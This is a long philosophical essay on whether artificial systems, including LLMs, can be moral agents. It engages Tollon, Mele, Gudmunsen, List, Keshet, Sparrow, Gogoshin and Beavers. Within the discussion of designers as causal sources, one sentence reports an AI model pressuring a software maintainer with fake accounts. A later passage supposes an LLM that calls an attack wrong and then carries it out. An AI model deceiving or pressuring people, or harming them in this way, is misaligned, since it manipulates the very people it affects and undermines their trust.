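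Nobody can observe another person's experience directly. In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) uses this problem against any theory that requires inner states for moral agency. His target is Deborah Johnson's view that an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must cause its action. We infer these states from behaviour and cannot verify them, so he concludes that we could not show even that humans meet Johnson's requirement. He recommends judging agents by their observable functions instead.

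But a requirement can be correct even if we can't check whether someone meets it. Whether a will is genuine depends on who signed it, even if everyone who saw it signed has died. Moral agency could likewise depend on consciousness even if nobody ever found a way to detect it. Tollon's argument would also rule out too much, because it counts equally against requiring beliefs and desires, and it is hard to see how anyone could act for a reason without those.

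We don't need certainty to attribute experience to other people, since their behaviour and biology are both evidence of it. A machine might share only our behaviour, so the problem of other minds is more serious for machines, but it is still a problem about evidence.

Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that algorithms are sentient, noting that she can't prove that rocks aren't sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that it is unfair to demand proof about a machine's motives that we can't give about our own. These positions are compatible, because we can reasonably ask for good evidence that a machine is conscious without demanding proof that nobody could give about another person.

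The problem would disappear if there were no hidden fact about consciousness to discover. Torrance (2014) contrasts realists, who think whether a being can suffer is an objective matter, with social-relational theorists, who think it depends on what people attribute to the being or agree about. On the social-relational view, the attendant would be conscious if enough of us treated it as conscious. This is very hard to believe about people. Madva mentions colonialists and doctors who denied that some human beings could feel the full range of moral emotions, and they were wrong no matter how many others agreed with them.

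### What follows for the argument from replication

Suppose a moral agent must be conscious, and the inventory lists only functional roles. A zombie would then have everything on the inventory without being a moral agent. Premise 4 covers every possible being, so it is false if zombies are even possible. A defender of the argument could save Premise 4 by adding felt experience to the inventory, but engineers would then have to build a machine that feels, and Lerchner thinks no program could make a computer feel.

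She could instead say that "possible" means "possible under the laws of nature". If Chalmers is right, those laws guarantee that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. Zombies would then be conceivable but naturally impossible, so they would no longer be counterexamples to Premise 4. The argument remains valid as long as "possible" has this meaning in every premise. However, this protects the argument only for machines that copy a human brain very closely, which an LLM does not.

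If consciousness is not required, the inventory can leave out felt guilt and compassion, and the argument needs functionalism only about thought and motivation. Building the machine might still be hard because, as Semler points out, consciousness plays a large part in human morality, and engineers would have to find a substitute. She also argues in her thesis that a machine without consciousness could not play some roles in the moral community, even if it was a moral agent. Forgiving a friend might be one of them, if Madva is right about Zed.

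For now, we can't be sure which of these is the case. Shepherd (2020) writes that the debate has so far failed to settle what it is about consciousness that seems so important to moral responsibility. But being unsure about the requirement is different from being unsure whether a particular machine is conscious, and the objection defeats a machine's claim to be a moral agent only if the requirement is correct *and* the machine is not conscious. Let r be the probability that consciousness is required and c the probability that the machine is conscious. If these are independent, the objection succeeds with probability

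r × (1 − c)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that moral agency requires consciousness, and a 10 per cent chance that the attendant is conscious. They should give the objection a 54 per cent chance of succeeding against the attendant. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how someone could doubt that the attendant is conscious and still be nearly undecided about whether the objection disqualifies it.

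The objection that a moral agent must be conscious is easier to answer if the claim is only that AI *can* be a moral agent, because one possible conscious artificial system would be enough. An artificial brain with the same cells and chemistry as ours would be a good candidate, even for people who are certain that no computer could feel anything.

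## Can a designed system act on its own account and be held responsible?

An artificial brain with the same cells and chemistry as ours might feel everything a person feels, but its makers would have decided what it cared about. Suppose two attendants work at the same railway station. One of them, Nora, grew up above her parents' pharmacy, where people came in at all hours with sick children. At sixteen she thought strangers' troubles were none of her business, but she changed her mind after a passer-by sat with her father through a heart attack. The other attendant left the laboratory last week. Its makers gave it the same moral capacities and values as Nora because the railway had ordered an attendant that stops for people in trouble. Both notice the same distress, weigh the same reasons and feel the same guilt when they make a mistake.

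Premise 4 of the argument from replication implies that Nora and the new attendant are both moral agents, since both have the moral capacities. Some critics think that only Nora is, because the new attendant's values really belong to its makers or because it is not free. Others say that it has not lived a life that would give weight to its words or remorse.

### Mele's manipulation cases

Critics of machine moral agency usually point to a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they can build it into the next model. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that robots are conscious, have emotions, reflect on their values and keep those best supported by reasons. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible for what it does, because responsibility also depends on how it came to have these capacities. If engineers put them there, the robot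 lacks autonomy in the sense of self-government, even if it is autonomous in the engineers' sense, as a self-driving car is.

Their argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that responsibility has a historical condition, meaning that it depends partly on how a person came to be the way she is. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys it. Beth has many other interests. As Gudmunsen (2023) recounts in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at Leeds, the dean fails to persuade Beth to work harder, so he has a team of rogue scientists rewrite her values to match Ann's. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm but fully endorses it. The two women now have the same values and the same powers of reflection, yet Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, the difference must lie in their pasts.

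The scientists overrode values Beth already had, whereas the new attendant had none until its makers supplied them. Another of Mele's cases is closer to the attendant's. Diana, who can predict the whole future of a deterministic universe, assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a certain thing thirty years later. In a modified version, she plans everything he will ever do.

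Derk Pereboom describes a similar case. Neuroscientists program a man named Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and as a result he eventually decides to kill another man. Plum can generally regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and he does not act on an irresistible urge. Pereboom says that Plum is not responsible, because his decision results from programming beyond his control. He adds that it cannot matter whether the neuroscientists programmed Plum a few seconds or forty years before the decision. Gudmunsen points out that the neuroscientists are fallible, which makes them more like real engineers than Diana is. He thinks that neither Ernie nor Plum is responsible.

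### Whether upbringing is any different

Everyone's values come at least partly from causes outside their control. Nora didn't choose to grow up above a pharmacy, and her parents had been praising her for kindness since before she could talk. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson conclude that it makes no difference whether those causes include a manipulator, so Beth is responsible. John Martin Fischer agrees with them about Ernie and Plum but not about Beth. He thinks the scientists replaced Beth's way of making decisions with one that wasn't hers, whereas Plum's is his own because he never had another. On Fischer's view, the new attendant could be responsible too. Behdadi and Munthe report the same reply in the debate about machines, which is that it is hard to find a condition that excludes everything designed but still includes human beings.

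Hakli and Mäkelä respond in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that they do not object to outside causes as such. They hold that a person can be autonomous in a fully deterministic world if her choices come from her own authentic goals and values, but that products of engineering cannot be autonomous in this way. Gudmunsen objects that this misses the point. Frankfurt and Fischer already accept that people can be autonomous in a deterministic world, and they want to know why a value from an engineer is less authentic than one from a parent.

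One of Hakli and Mäkelä's own examples makes their view harder to defend. The son of a tyrannical soldier absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uneasy, rethinks nearly everything he believes and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot. But they have already supposed, for the sake of argument, that robots can reflect critically on their values and adopt better ones, which is what the son did. A defender of the historical condition could point out that the engineers also installed the standards by which the robot judges its values, but the son's standards came from somewhere too.

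### Tracing an action to its source

Gudmunsen tries to specify how manipulation differs from upbringing. Under his condition, Agentless Sources, someone is not responsible for an action if another agent's action is its causal source. A causal source, an idea he takes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is roughly the earlier factor on which the action depends most reliably across different circumstances. Suppose you decide to go home. If you had decided to stay out, you would have stayed out, and if it had been raining, you would still have gone home, so your decision is the source. But if a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the kidnapper's action is the source.

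Deery and Nahmias allowed impersonal causes to count against an agent's responsibility as well. Gudmunsen does not, because a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes would still be responsible even if the pothole turned out to be the causal source of the crash. He also does not require the other agent to intend the result, since he thinks people can manipulate one another by accident.

Nora meets this condition. Her parents may be the source of some of her habits, but evolution, chance and her own decisions account for much more of what she does. Someone whose parents had indoctrinated her from birth might not meet it. The new attendant seems to fail, because it would have ignored strangers if its makers had wanted it to. Gudmunsen thinks every existing AI system fails for the same reason. He thinks giving a system random desires would not help much, because designers who wrote the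 list of possible desires would still be the source, and a randomly generated list would probably not produce a coherent agent. He recommends letting artificial organisms evolve, so that selection shapes what they want.

Suppose Beth passes through an electrical field that happens to change her values exactly as the scientists would have. Mele thinks this would undermine her autonomy just as much. The condition commits Gudmunsen to saying that she remains autonomous, because no other agent changed her, and he accepts this. But in both cases Beth ends up with values she had no part in forming, and it is hard to see why her responsibility should depend on whether an agent caused the change.

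A designer is also probably not always the source of what a complex machine does. The attendant's makers decided that it would stop for people in trouble, but not that it would abandon an errand at ten past four to sit with one particular woman. That depended on what it noticed and how it weighed it. Developers of LLMs have even less control over particular actions. Anthropic did not choose to have Claude Mythos 5 pressure a software maintainer with fake accounts. The makers may still be the source of a machine's general tendencies, but parents can be the source of a child's tendency to be honest in the same way.

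Perhaps Beth's history is a problem because the scientists bypassed her own judgement. If so, the new attendant's position could improve. After a week it has hardly had time to examine the values its makers gave it, but after ten years it might have examined them, dropped some and kept the rest for reasons of its own. It could do this only if its makers had left it a real chance of rejecting them. Bartek Chomanski discusses artificial servants whose programmers make them find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. Such a servant might reflect on its life as often as it liked and always approve of it, because its programmers had made it almost unable to choose any other. A defender of Premise 4 could therefore accept that a moral agent must have had a fair chance to apply its capacities to its own values, which is a modest historical condition that manufactured beings could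 meet.

### The moral decision machine

Gudmunsen also describes a machine that copies its moral judgements from people, one decision at a time. In the distant future, computer scientists compile hundreds of years of human moral decisions and the detailed circumstances of each. When the moral decision machine has to act, it gathers the facts of its situation, finds a recorded situation that matches in every relevant respect, and does what the person in the record did. Suppose it is negotiating with a hostage taker. It copies a cautious negotiator until the hostage taker does something that this negotiator never faced. Then it looks for a new match, and may find an impulsive negotiator who immediately plans to storm the building.

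Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds adequately to moral reasons, because the reasons in a situation depend on its facts, the person in the record responded to them, and the machine repeats her response. He offers it as a counterexample to philosophers who think that responding to moral reasons requires emotions or a distinctively human kind of judgement. But he denies that the machine is a moral agent, because it defers to other people about everything. He compares it with Alison Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong, and believes this without thinking further. Many philosophers see a problem with how Eleanor forms her belief. One explanation is that the belief does not express her own values, just as the machine's actions never express values of its own.

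If Gudmunsen were right on both points, the machine would count against Premise 4, because it would respond to moral reasons as well as people do and still not be a moral agent. But he admits that it might be unable to identify or understand the reasons behind what it does. If so, it lacks a capacity that is on even the shortest list, the ability to recognise a reason as a reason, and is like the lookup table, which has no reasons to weigh.

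He suggests that many real systems defer in a similar way, including those that learn from human feedback. LLMs may do so too, he says, though he calls learning from human data a borderline case. The comparison does not fit LLMs well, because an ordinary LLM does not search its training text for a matching case when it answers, and it can respond to cases nobody has described before. Children also learn much of their morality from what adults tell them, and philosophers who disapprove of Eleanor's belief do not usually object to that. It matters more whether the learner can come to see why the advice was good, and reject it when it wasn't.

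### Tonkens's dilemma and White's answer

Kant thought that a moral agent must be rational and free, and must give itself the moral law instead of taking it from outside. In 2009 Ryan Tonkens argued that this standard leaves the designers of moral machines without an acceptable option, a dilemma that White sets out in *Autonomous Reboot*. If a machine is not free, it is not a moral agent in Kant's sense, however well it behaves. Tonkens gives the example of a military robot that cannot withhold fire when given a sound order to shoot. If the machine is free, it can act wrongly, although its designers wanted one that always acts ethically. Making it would also break Kant's rule against treating a rational being merely as a means. And people would owe it respect and rights like their own, which Tonkens assumes its designers would not want to grant.

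White agrees that a robot whose program blocks forbidden actions is not a Kantian moral agent. But he argues that Kant's ethics requires us to create fully autonomous machines, and that we must admit them to the moral community. He compares engineers to parents. We expect a tool to work perfectly from the start, but a child becomes autonomous gradually, and her parents may be responsible for what she does until then.

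The comparison with parents answers part of the dilemma. Kant's rule forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. A couple who have a child partly because they need help on the farm do not wrong her if they also care for her and let her choose another life. Engineers could treat a free machine in the same way, though a company that built one to own it could not. White's claim that we have a duty to create such machines is harder to accept, because if we never made any, we would have wronged nobody.

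Even if it were wrong to make the attendant, it could still be a moral agent. People sometimes have children for terrible reasons, and those children grow up to be responsible for what they do.

### Free will in three conditions

*Can AI systems have free will?*, by Christian List, uses a less demanding standard than Kant's. A system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
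- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

To decide whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we have good reason to explain what it does in terms of beliefs and choices. A chess computer probably does not qualify, because a rule that leads from each position on the board to the next explains its play just as well as saying that it chooses its moves. If a system is so complex that nobody can in practice explain it without mentioning beliefs and choices, List takes this as evidence that it really has them.

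Suppose the attendant intends to help a woman and stops. Its intention had causal control over the stop if the attendant would have walked on without the intention, and would also have stopped in similar circumstances whenever it had the intention. The exact state of its circuits did not have this control, because the attendant would have stopped even if that state had been slightly different.

A machine running a deterministic program seems unable to meet the second condition, since its exact state at any moment fixes what it does next. List replies that many exact states can correspond to the same state of mind. The attendant's circuits might be in any of a vast number of states when it sees a woman crying and knows that it is late for an errand. Some of these states might lead it to stop and others to walk on. Both actions are therefore possible given only its state of mind, and List thinks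 this is the kind of possibility that free will requires.

A sceptic's objection that the attendant is always in one exact state, and could have done only one thing in that state, cannot show that Nora is a moral agent and the attendant is not. The same may be true of Nora, so if the objection is good, it also counts against human free will.

List also considers the objection that current AI systems mostly act only when someone prompts them. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is real even though it is dormant for part of the year.

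All three conditions concern what a being is like now, so Beth and Plum could meet them. List says that nobody could have free will if it required control over everything that shaped their personality. Hakli and Mäkelä could therefore agree that the new attendant has free will and still deny that it is responsible.

### Keshet on sampling and choosing

Keshet sets stricter conditions for responsibility. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to make commitments, which means taking its actions as its own and being able to answer for them. Its thoughts must also mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty but not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks the outputs of LLMs likewise have meaning only for the people who read them.

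Keshet also argues that LLMs do not choose what they write. At each step, an LLM calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and a separate procedure picks one. After "I will", for example, it might give "come" a probability of 60 per cent and "try" 30 per cent. The procedure can always take the most probable word, or it can draw at random, so the same prompt may produce different answers. Keshet says that a random draw is not a choice, because the model does not endorse one word over the other. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and then select one, since they select by likelihood, consistency or someone else's scoring rule.

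He is right about the draw, but List's account of free will does not depend on randomness. Something like a choice could also occur before the draw, when the model calculates the probabilities from everything in the conversation. If a user added that a friend would be stranded without a lift, the probability of "come" might rise from 60 to 99 per cent. The friend's need would have influenced the answer before the draw.

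Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to the system. Functionalists can agree, since they never thought matching behaviour was enough. He adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning and ownership of one's actions. But functionalists think the right organisation would provide both, so this gives them no reason to change their minds.

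His reply to compatibilists has a similar problem. Compatibilists think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and many of them hold that freedom consists in responding to reasons. Keshet says his account is compatible with this view, but that LLMs fail to meet even its conditions because statistical correlations govern what they do. But this doesn't show that LLMs fail to respond to reasons. Electrical and chemical signals govern what Nora's brain does, and she responds to reasons. We need experiments to find out whether an LLM does too, and so far the results vary with the model and the task.

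Keshet gives the example of a model that says people ought to keep promises, later justifies breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two. Researchers can test for this too. The best models' results in Lazar's coherence tests were far from perfect, but they are hard to explain if the models have no ability to reconcile such conflicts. Keshet also describes models as learning only to predict text, with sampling added after training, which overlooks post-training.

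His point about ownership is better. A woman who promises on Monday to return a book can recognise on Friday that she is bound to return it. An LLM that keeps no record of past conversations cannot do this, however well it reasons about promises. But a different machine could keep track of its promises and treat them as binding. The station attendant that kept returning to its mistake, and acted differently because of it, would be treating its past as its own.

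### Sparrow on remorse and a life of one's own

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) argues that a good memory would not be enough. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who thinks that a moral problem always belongs to a particular person. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. The father will probably live another ten years in worse health if the doctors do everything they can, but otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks that Adam has hardly thought at all. Nobody would say this about a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments, because it does not matter who does a calculation. Adam cannot hand over his decision in the same way, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about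 what *he* did.

Sparrow also thinks that the force of a moral claim depends partly on who makes it. The same words can be profound from someone who has lived by them and banal on a tea towel. He says machines have no lives that could give their words this force. He also says their decisions are not decisions *for them*, because we cannot make sense of a machine feeling remorse. To make sense of it, we would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting the machine's life or forgiveness transforming it. The machine would also need a face and body expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from false.

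In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the story about Adam. In her version, an AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide, time is running out, and nobody knows him better than Hal does. Asking Hal now seems sensible, and Adam is still responsible for the decision. Gogoshin also points out that people do wrong more often through weakness or selfishness than through ignorance of what is right, and that a machine might be better at following its own advice. It might even notice and act on what matters morally without being able to feel remorse. She adds that she might read the tea towel's message, think it over and decide to live by it.

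Hal does not show that a machine could be a moral agent, as Gogoshin acknowledges, since it could predict Adam's choices without having any values of its own. Her suggestion about remorse is more promising. Remorse punishes people for what they have done and makes them behave better, and something other than remorse might improve a machine's behaviour. But Sparrow values remorse for more than its effects, because he thinks a being that could never feel it could not face a moral decision as its own. Véliz similarly thinks a being that has never felt pain cannot understand cruelty, and anyone who rejects her argument will probably reject this part of Sparrow's.

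His point about having a life applies to the new attendant even though it can feel guilt. If it warns a colleague never to assume that a man is drunk, the warning carries little weight in its first week, but the colleague has reason to listen ten years later, when the attendant has once walked past a man who was having a stroke. Sparrow says he struggles to imagine machines with this kind of individuality, but he allows that if they gained the moral reality of persons through their place in our daily lives, it might be unclear whether they were still machines. His argument therefore counts against machines that have no life among us, but it does not show that a manufactured being could never have one.

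### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Hakli and Mäkelä summarise Sparrow's earlier argument that we cannot hold someone responsible unless it is at least conceivable to reward or punish them. Sparrow saw this as a problem for robots, because they cannot suffer. The objection would apply to a machine without feelings, but not to the new attendant, since it feels guilt as Nora does.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that such a machine could still be responsible. She starts with how praise and blame affect people. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house, then stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. He already knows that breaking promises is wrong, so his friend's resentment does not teach him that. The resentment stings, which makes him less likely to break a promise again. Gogoshin concludes that blame conditions behaviour but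 cannot directly affect the reasons behind it, which nobody can observe. If our practices of praise and blame set the standard for responsibility, a responsible agent is one that can reliably conform to moral norms, and a robot might be able to do that. She says that being programmed does not rule this out, because praise and blame program people too, though weakly enough that they can still change course.

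Gogoshin's standard leaves out much of what people care about when they blame one another. They treat accidental harm very differently from intended harm, even though they cannot observe intentions. The standard also has an odd result, which she accepts. Adults who consistently break moral norms count as lacking the capacity to follow them reliably, so they are not responsible, and a career fraudster could cite his long record as an excuse.

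She argues for admitting robots to the moral community on the terms she thinks we already apply to one another, but she grants that her robots would not be morally autonomous, since they would follow moral rules without being able to give themselves the moral law. Her argument therefore does not show that they would be moral agents in the fuller sense that Premise 4 requires.

Gogoshin accepts that blaming a robot might be pointless, but says that someone can be responsible even when there is no good reason to blame them. She also accepts that blaming something that cannot feel guilt would create a "blame vacuum" and could lead people to look for a scapegoat. Her solution is to set up institutions that take responsibility on the wrongdoer's behalf and help the person harmed. She thinks we need these anyway for people who cannot answer for their actions, for example because of addiction or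 mental disorder.

Nobody could punish a machine that cannot suffer if the purpose of punishment is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve. But people also punish to prevent further harm and to make wrongdoers put things right, and neither purpose requires the machine to feel anything. Gogoshin suggests that a robot could learn from people's disapproval as a reinforcement learning system learns from a low reward, and that it might do repair work too dangerous for a person.

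It does not require the robot to be a moral agent either, since recalling a car with faulty brakes also prevents further harm. To hold the attendant responsible, people would have to give it reasons and expect it to respond to them. If a nurse explains that a stroke can look like drunkenness, and the attendant then checks on the next man lying on the platform, it has learned from its mistake much as Nora might. But if engineers rewrite its values overnight, they do to it what the dean's scientists did to Beth. By Mele's reasoning, the attendant would deserve less credit for checking on the man than if the nurse had persuaded it.

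## What a machine moral agent would mean for theories of right and wrong

Suppose the attendant learns from the nurse's explanation and all four premises of the argument from replication are true. The attendant is then a moral agent, and its makers can trace each step from the sight of a man lying on the platform to the judgement that someone ought to check on him, which nobody can do for Nora. Some philosophers fear that such a machine would make morality look like a mere mechanism, in people as well as in machines. Others hope it would help explain how people make moral judgements.

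### Beavers and ethical nihilism

Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, starts with the word "thinking". In 1950 Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Beavers observes that researchers have since come to treat thinking as a kind of computation, separate from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. His phone may be smart, he says, but he doesn't take that to mean it is wise. He fears that the word "moral" will change in the same way. His argument goes roughly like this:

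1. Engineers who want to build a moral machine need a test of success, and the test they can use is behaviour, as in the Moral Turing Test.
2. A machine could pass that test without conscience, guilt or any inner life.
3. So an inner life is one way of being moral, but not a requirement.
4. If it is not a requirement, being responsible for an act is no different from causing it.
5. Ethics as people have understood it depends on that difference.

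Beavers calls the result ethical nihilism. People would still have pangs of conscience, but might come to see them as a quirk of human biology with no moral importance.

Even if step 3 is true of moral agents in general, people may still need an inner life. Fish live without lungs, but people still need them. Similarly, we may need guilt to learn from our mistakes even if a machine can learn without it. Step 4 is false if a moral agent needs the capacities on even the shortest list. A spam filter that loses a biopsy result causes harm, but it does not recognise, weigh or care about reasons. The attendant does all three, so what it is responsible for differs from what it merely causes, even if it feels nothing. Beavers's argument is more effective against Floridi and Sanders, who count the filter as a moral agent.

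His prediction about what people will come to believe could still be right. A manager who has worked for years with machines that correct their mistakes without remorse might lose patience with Nora, who takes a week to get over her own mistakes. But the history of the word "thinking" is only weak evidence for the prediction, since people who talk about smart phones can still tell cleverness from wisdom.

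White takes Beavers's worry seriously, and notes that Kant also warned of a "quiet death" of morality if people reduced autonomy to the physical order of nature. White thinks this reduction would leave out the moment when someone discovers that she could have done better and regrets it. He proposes building machines that can have such moments too. A machine that felt guilt would give nobody a reason to think guilt dispensable, so Beavers's worry applies mostly to machines with only the shortest list of capacities.

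### Whether explaining a judgement undermines it

A second argument for nihilism is that if engineers can explain the attendant's judgement without mentioning right and wrong, then right and wrong may seem to have had nothing to do with it, and the same may be true of human judgements. *Moral Nihilism and Its Implications* makes a somewhat similar argument. It says that evolutionary psychology can explain where morality probably came from and how it works, but has not justified any particular values, and that nobody has refuted the view that moral judgements lack justification. It concludes that we are left with nihilism.

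But an answer can be justified even when we can explain the mechanism that produced it, provided the mechanism's answers vary with the correct ones. When someone enters 12 × 12 into a pocket calculator, an engineer can explain why it displays 144 by describing only currents and switches. The user is still justified in relying on the answer, because the designers arranged the circuits to display the product of whatever numbers are entered. A broken calculator that displayed 144 whatever anyone entered would also give the right answer for 12 × 12, but once you knew how it worked, you would have no reason to trust it.

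This is harder to find out in ethics. Anyone who doubts the calculator can lay out twelve rows of twelve pebbles and count them, but we seem able to check a moral judgement only by making other moral judgements. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) draws a similar contrast with science. Chemists can run an experiment to see whether a molecule has the properties a theory says it has, but it is much harder to conceive of such an experiment in ethics.

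Evolutionary debunking arguments rely on this difficulty. People who believed they owed more to their own babies than to strangers' probably raised more surviving children. That could explain why most of us believe it, whether or not it is true. If evolution shaped our moral beliefs, it would be a lucky coincidence if they were also true. Counting is different because it probably helped our ancestors by giving them the right answers. Someone who saw three wolves go into a wood and two come out was safer if she knew that one was still there.

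This is a better argument than the one from mechanism alone, because it identifies evolution as what shaped our moral beliefs and gives a reason to think evolution had no connection with moral truth. But it mainly counts against the view that moral truth is independent of human attitudes. If what is right depends on what people care about, then evolution helped to determine what is right as well as what people believe about it.

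Peter Singer uses evolution more selectively. White (2013) explains in *Models of Moral Cognition* that Singer wants to separate the moral judgements we owe to our evolutionary and cultural history from those that have a rational basis, and discard the first kind. He thinks the only alternative is moral scepticism.

Klincewicz and Frank describe an experiment that shows how an explanation can discredit some judgements and not others. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Some participants choose between a programme that will save 200 of them and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most prefer the first. Others choose between a programme under which 400 will die and one with a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most of them prefer the second. The two pairs of programmes are the same, since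 saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so people's preferences depend on whether the description mentions survivors or deaths. This gives people a reason to distrust at least one of these preferences, but not their judgement that murder is wrong.

Discoveries like this would be easier if the makers fully understood their machine. They might find that the attendant judges it less urgent to help people with a certain accent. That would discredit those judgements, but not its judgement that it should check on a man who may be having a stroke. It would also discredit some of Nora's judgements, but only if hers worked the same way. Merely knowing that the attendant's judgements have a mechanical explanation would add little to what neuroscience has already suggested about our own.

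### A working model as a test of theories

Wallach is more hopeful about what people could learn from moral machines. White quotes his proposal that a comprehensive account of moral agency could serve as "a platform for testing the accuracy or viability of theories" about how people reach satisfactory decisions. Wallach thinks ethicists have focused too much on separate moral faculties, because moral skill emerges from many mechanisms working together.

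*The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach's article in Philosophy Now, quotes Daniel Dennett on the advantage of building things. In a philosopher's thought experiment, everyone does what the theory expects, so the result never surprises its author. Dennett repeats Ronald de Sousa's description of much philosophy as "intellectual tennis without a net", and says roboticists do have a net, though its height varies. Wallach's work on LIDA illustrates Dennett's point, because a programmer has to specify how a moral agent recognises a hurt expression, while a philosopher can simply write that it notices when it has upset someone.

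Researchers have already run small tests of this kind. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture based on the dual-process theory of moral decision-making* describes a program that learns how much weight to give moral rules relative to good and bad consequences. A large online experiment supported its predictions about how people learn.

A model could also help settle how people store moral knowledge. White recounts a 1989 talk in which the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised philosophers for assuming that people have something like a definition of each moral concept. Stich thought people might instead remember examples and stories, and judge a new case by how closely it resembles them. Engineers could build one model that used definitions and another that used examples, then see which made the same mistakes as people.

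Mistakes matter because two systems can reach the same answers by different methods. A child and a calculator can both multiply 38 by 47, but only the child is likely to forget to carry a digit. A model of human moral judgement should therefore have difficulty with the same cases as people, and should go wrong in similar ways when it is damaged. Suppose disabling one part of the model made it more likely to approve of smothering a baby to save a group, but no more likely to approve of abandoning one for convenience. Its judgements would then match those of the patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues, which would be much better evidence of a shared method than agreement on easy cases.

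A review of Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* objects that it seems to give too little reason for focusing on human morality. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to build safe robots, since a robot with a few rules that its owners can understand may be safer than one that thinks as people do. But a model has to resemble human judgement to test theories about it.

### What a copy without emotions would show

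Suppose engineers copied Nora's moral thinking but left out her emotions. The copy notices what matters, weighs reasons and holds back from acts it judges wrong, but it has no state, felt or unfelt, that plays the role of compassion or guilt. Over many years it gives the same verdicts as Nora, even on cases new to both, and new reasons change its mind whenever they would change hers.

The copy would refute at most some of the claims made by sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgement depends essentially on emotion.

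Some claim that emotions usually cause people's moral judgements. A machine that made the same judgements without emotions would show that emotions aren't necessary for making them, but people's judgements could still come from their emotions.

Another claim is that nobody could learn to make moral judgements without emotion. The copy would not refute this either, because it got its abilities from Nora, who had emotions when she acquired them. A better test would be whether a machine that started with no morality could learn it among people without feeling anything like distress at their suffering. If it could, emotion would not be necessary for learning morality, though human children might still need it.

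The strictest sentimentalists hold that a moral judgement consists partly of an emotion. They can say that the copy only reports what people like Nora would call wrong. The copy's success could not prove them mistaken, but it would make their view harder to accept, because they would have to say that only Nora makes a moral judgement even when she and the copy reach the same verdict for the same reasons and act on it.

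Finally, a sentimentalist may be making a claim about what makes acts wrong rather than how people judge them. Hume wrote that we gild or stain the world with our sentiments. If cruelty is wrong because of how people feel about it, a machine without feelings could still learn which acts are wrong, just as it could learn which jokes are funny without being amused. A system that replicated human moral capacities without feelings would therefore not be evidence against this view.

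It might also be hard to decide whether the engineers had left emotion out. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, notes that even the main defenders of the contrast between emotional and rational processes recognise its shortcomings. He turns to two ways of learning what to do. One attaches a value directly to an action from past experience, and the other works out an action's value from a model of what it will cause. The first might make someone reluctant to push a man off a footbridge because pushing people has turned out badly before, while the second would count the five lives saved. A copy that learned in both ways might be as reluctant as Nora to push him. Greene and a rationalist would agree about how the copy worked, but Greene could call its reluctance an emotional response, and the rationalist could say that it had never needed to be an emotion.

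### When a machine's statement is a moral judgement

The strict sentimentalist's objection raises the more general question of when a machine's statement counts as a moral judgement. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) argues that the answer depends on disputes in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true.

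One dispute is about what people do when they say that stealing is wrong. Cognitivists think they express a belief, which can be true or false, while non-cognitivists think they express something else, such as disapproval. Cognitivism makes better sense of sentences like "If stealing is wrong, then stealing bread is wrong", because someone can say this without disapproving of anything. Non-cognitivism more easily explains why moral judgements move people to act, and why people can still disagree about what is wrong after agreeing on all the other facts.

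Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgment requires motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motivation not to do it. They say that a psychopath who calls killing wrong without caring about it means only that other people call it wrong. Externalists say he does judge killing wrong but does not care that it is. An LLM that called an attack wrong and then carried it out could be described in either way.

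Frank and Klincewicz suggest that engineers could start with the least demanding combination of views: cognitivism, externalism and anti-realism (the denial that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks). A machine designed on these assumptions would only have to produce judgements with the structure of sentences. It would not need emotions, motivation or access to a moral reality. They think the closest existing theory is fictionalism, which says that our moral claims are systematically mistaken but that we should keep making them because they are useful.

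They acknowledge that a view may be easy to build into a machine and still be wrong about morality. But their standard is also too weak even for a cognitivist machine, because believing something takes more than producing a sentence. A departure board could display "Stealing is wrong" without believing it. Anti-realism, meanwhile, is unnecessary. Someone who gives the wrong answer to a moral question has still made a moral judgement, so a realist can say that a machine makes moral judgements without claiming that it detects moral facts.

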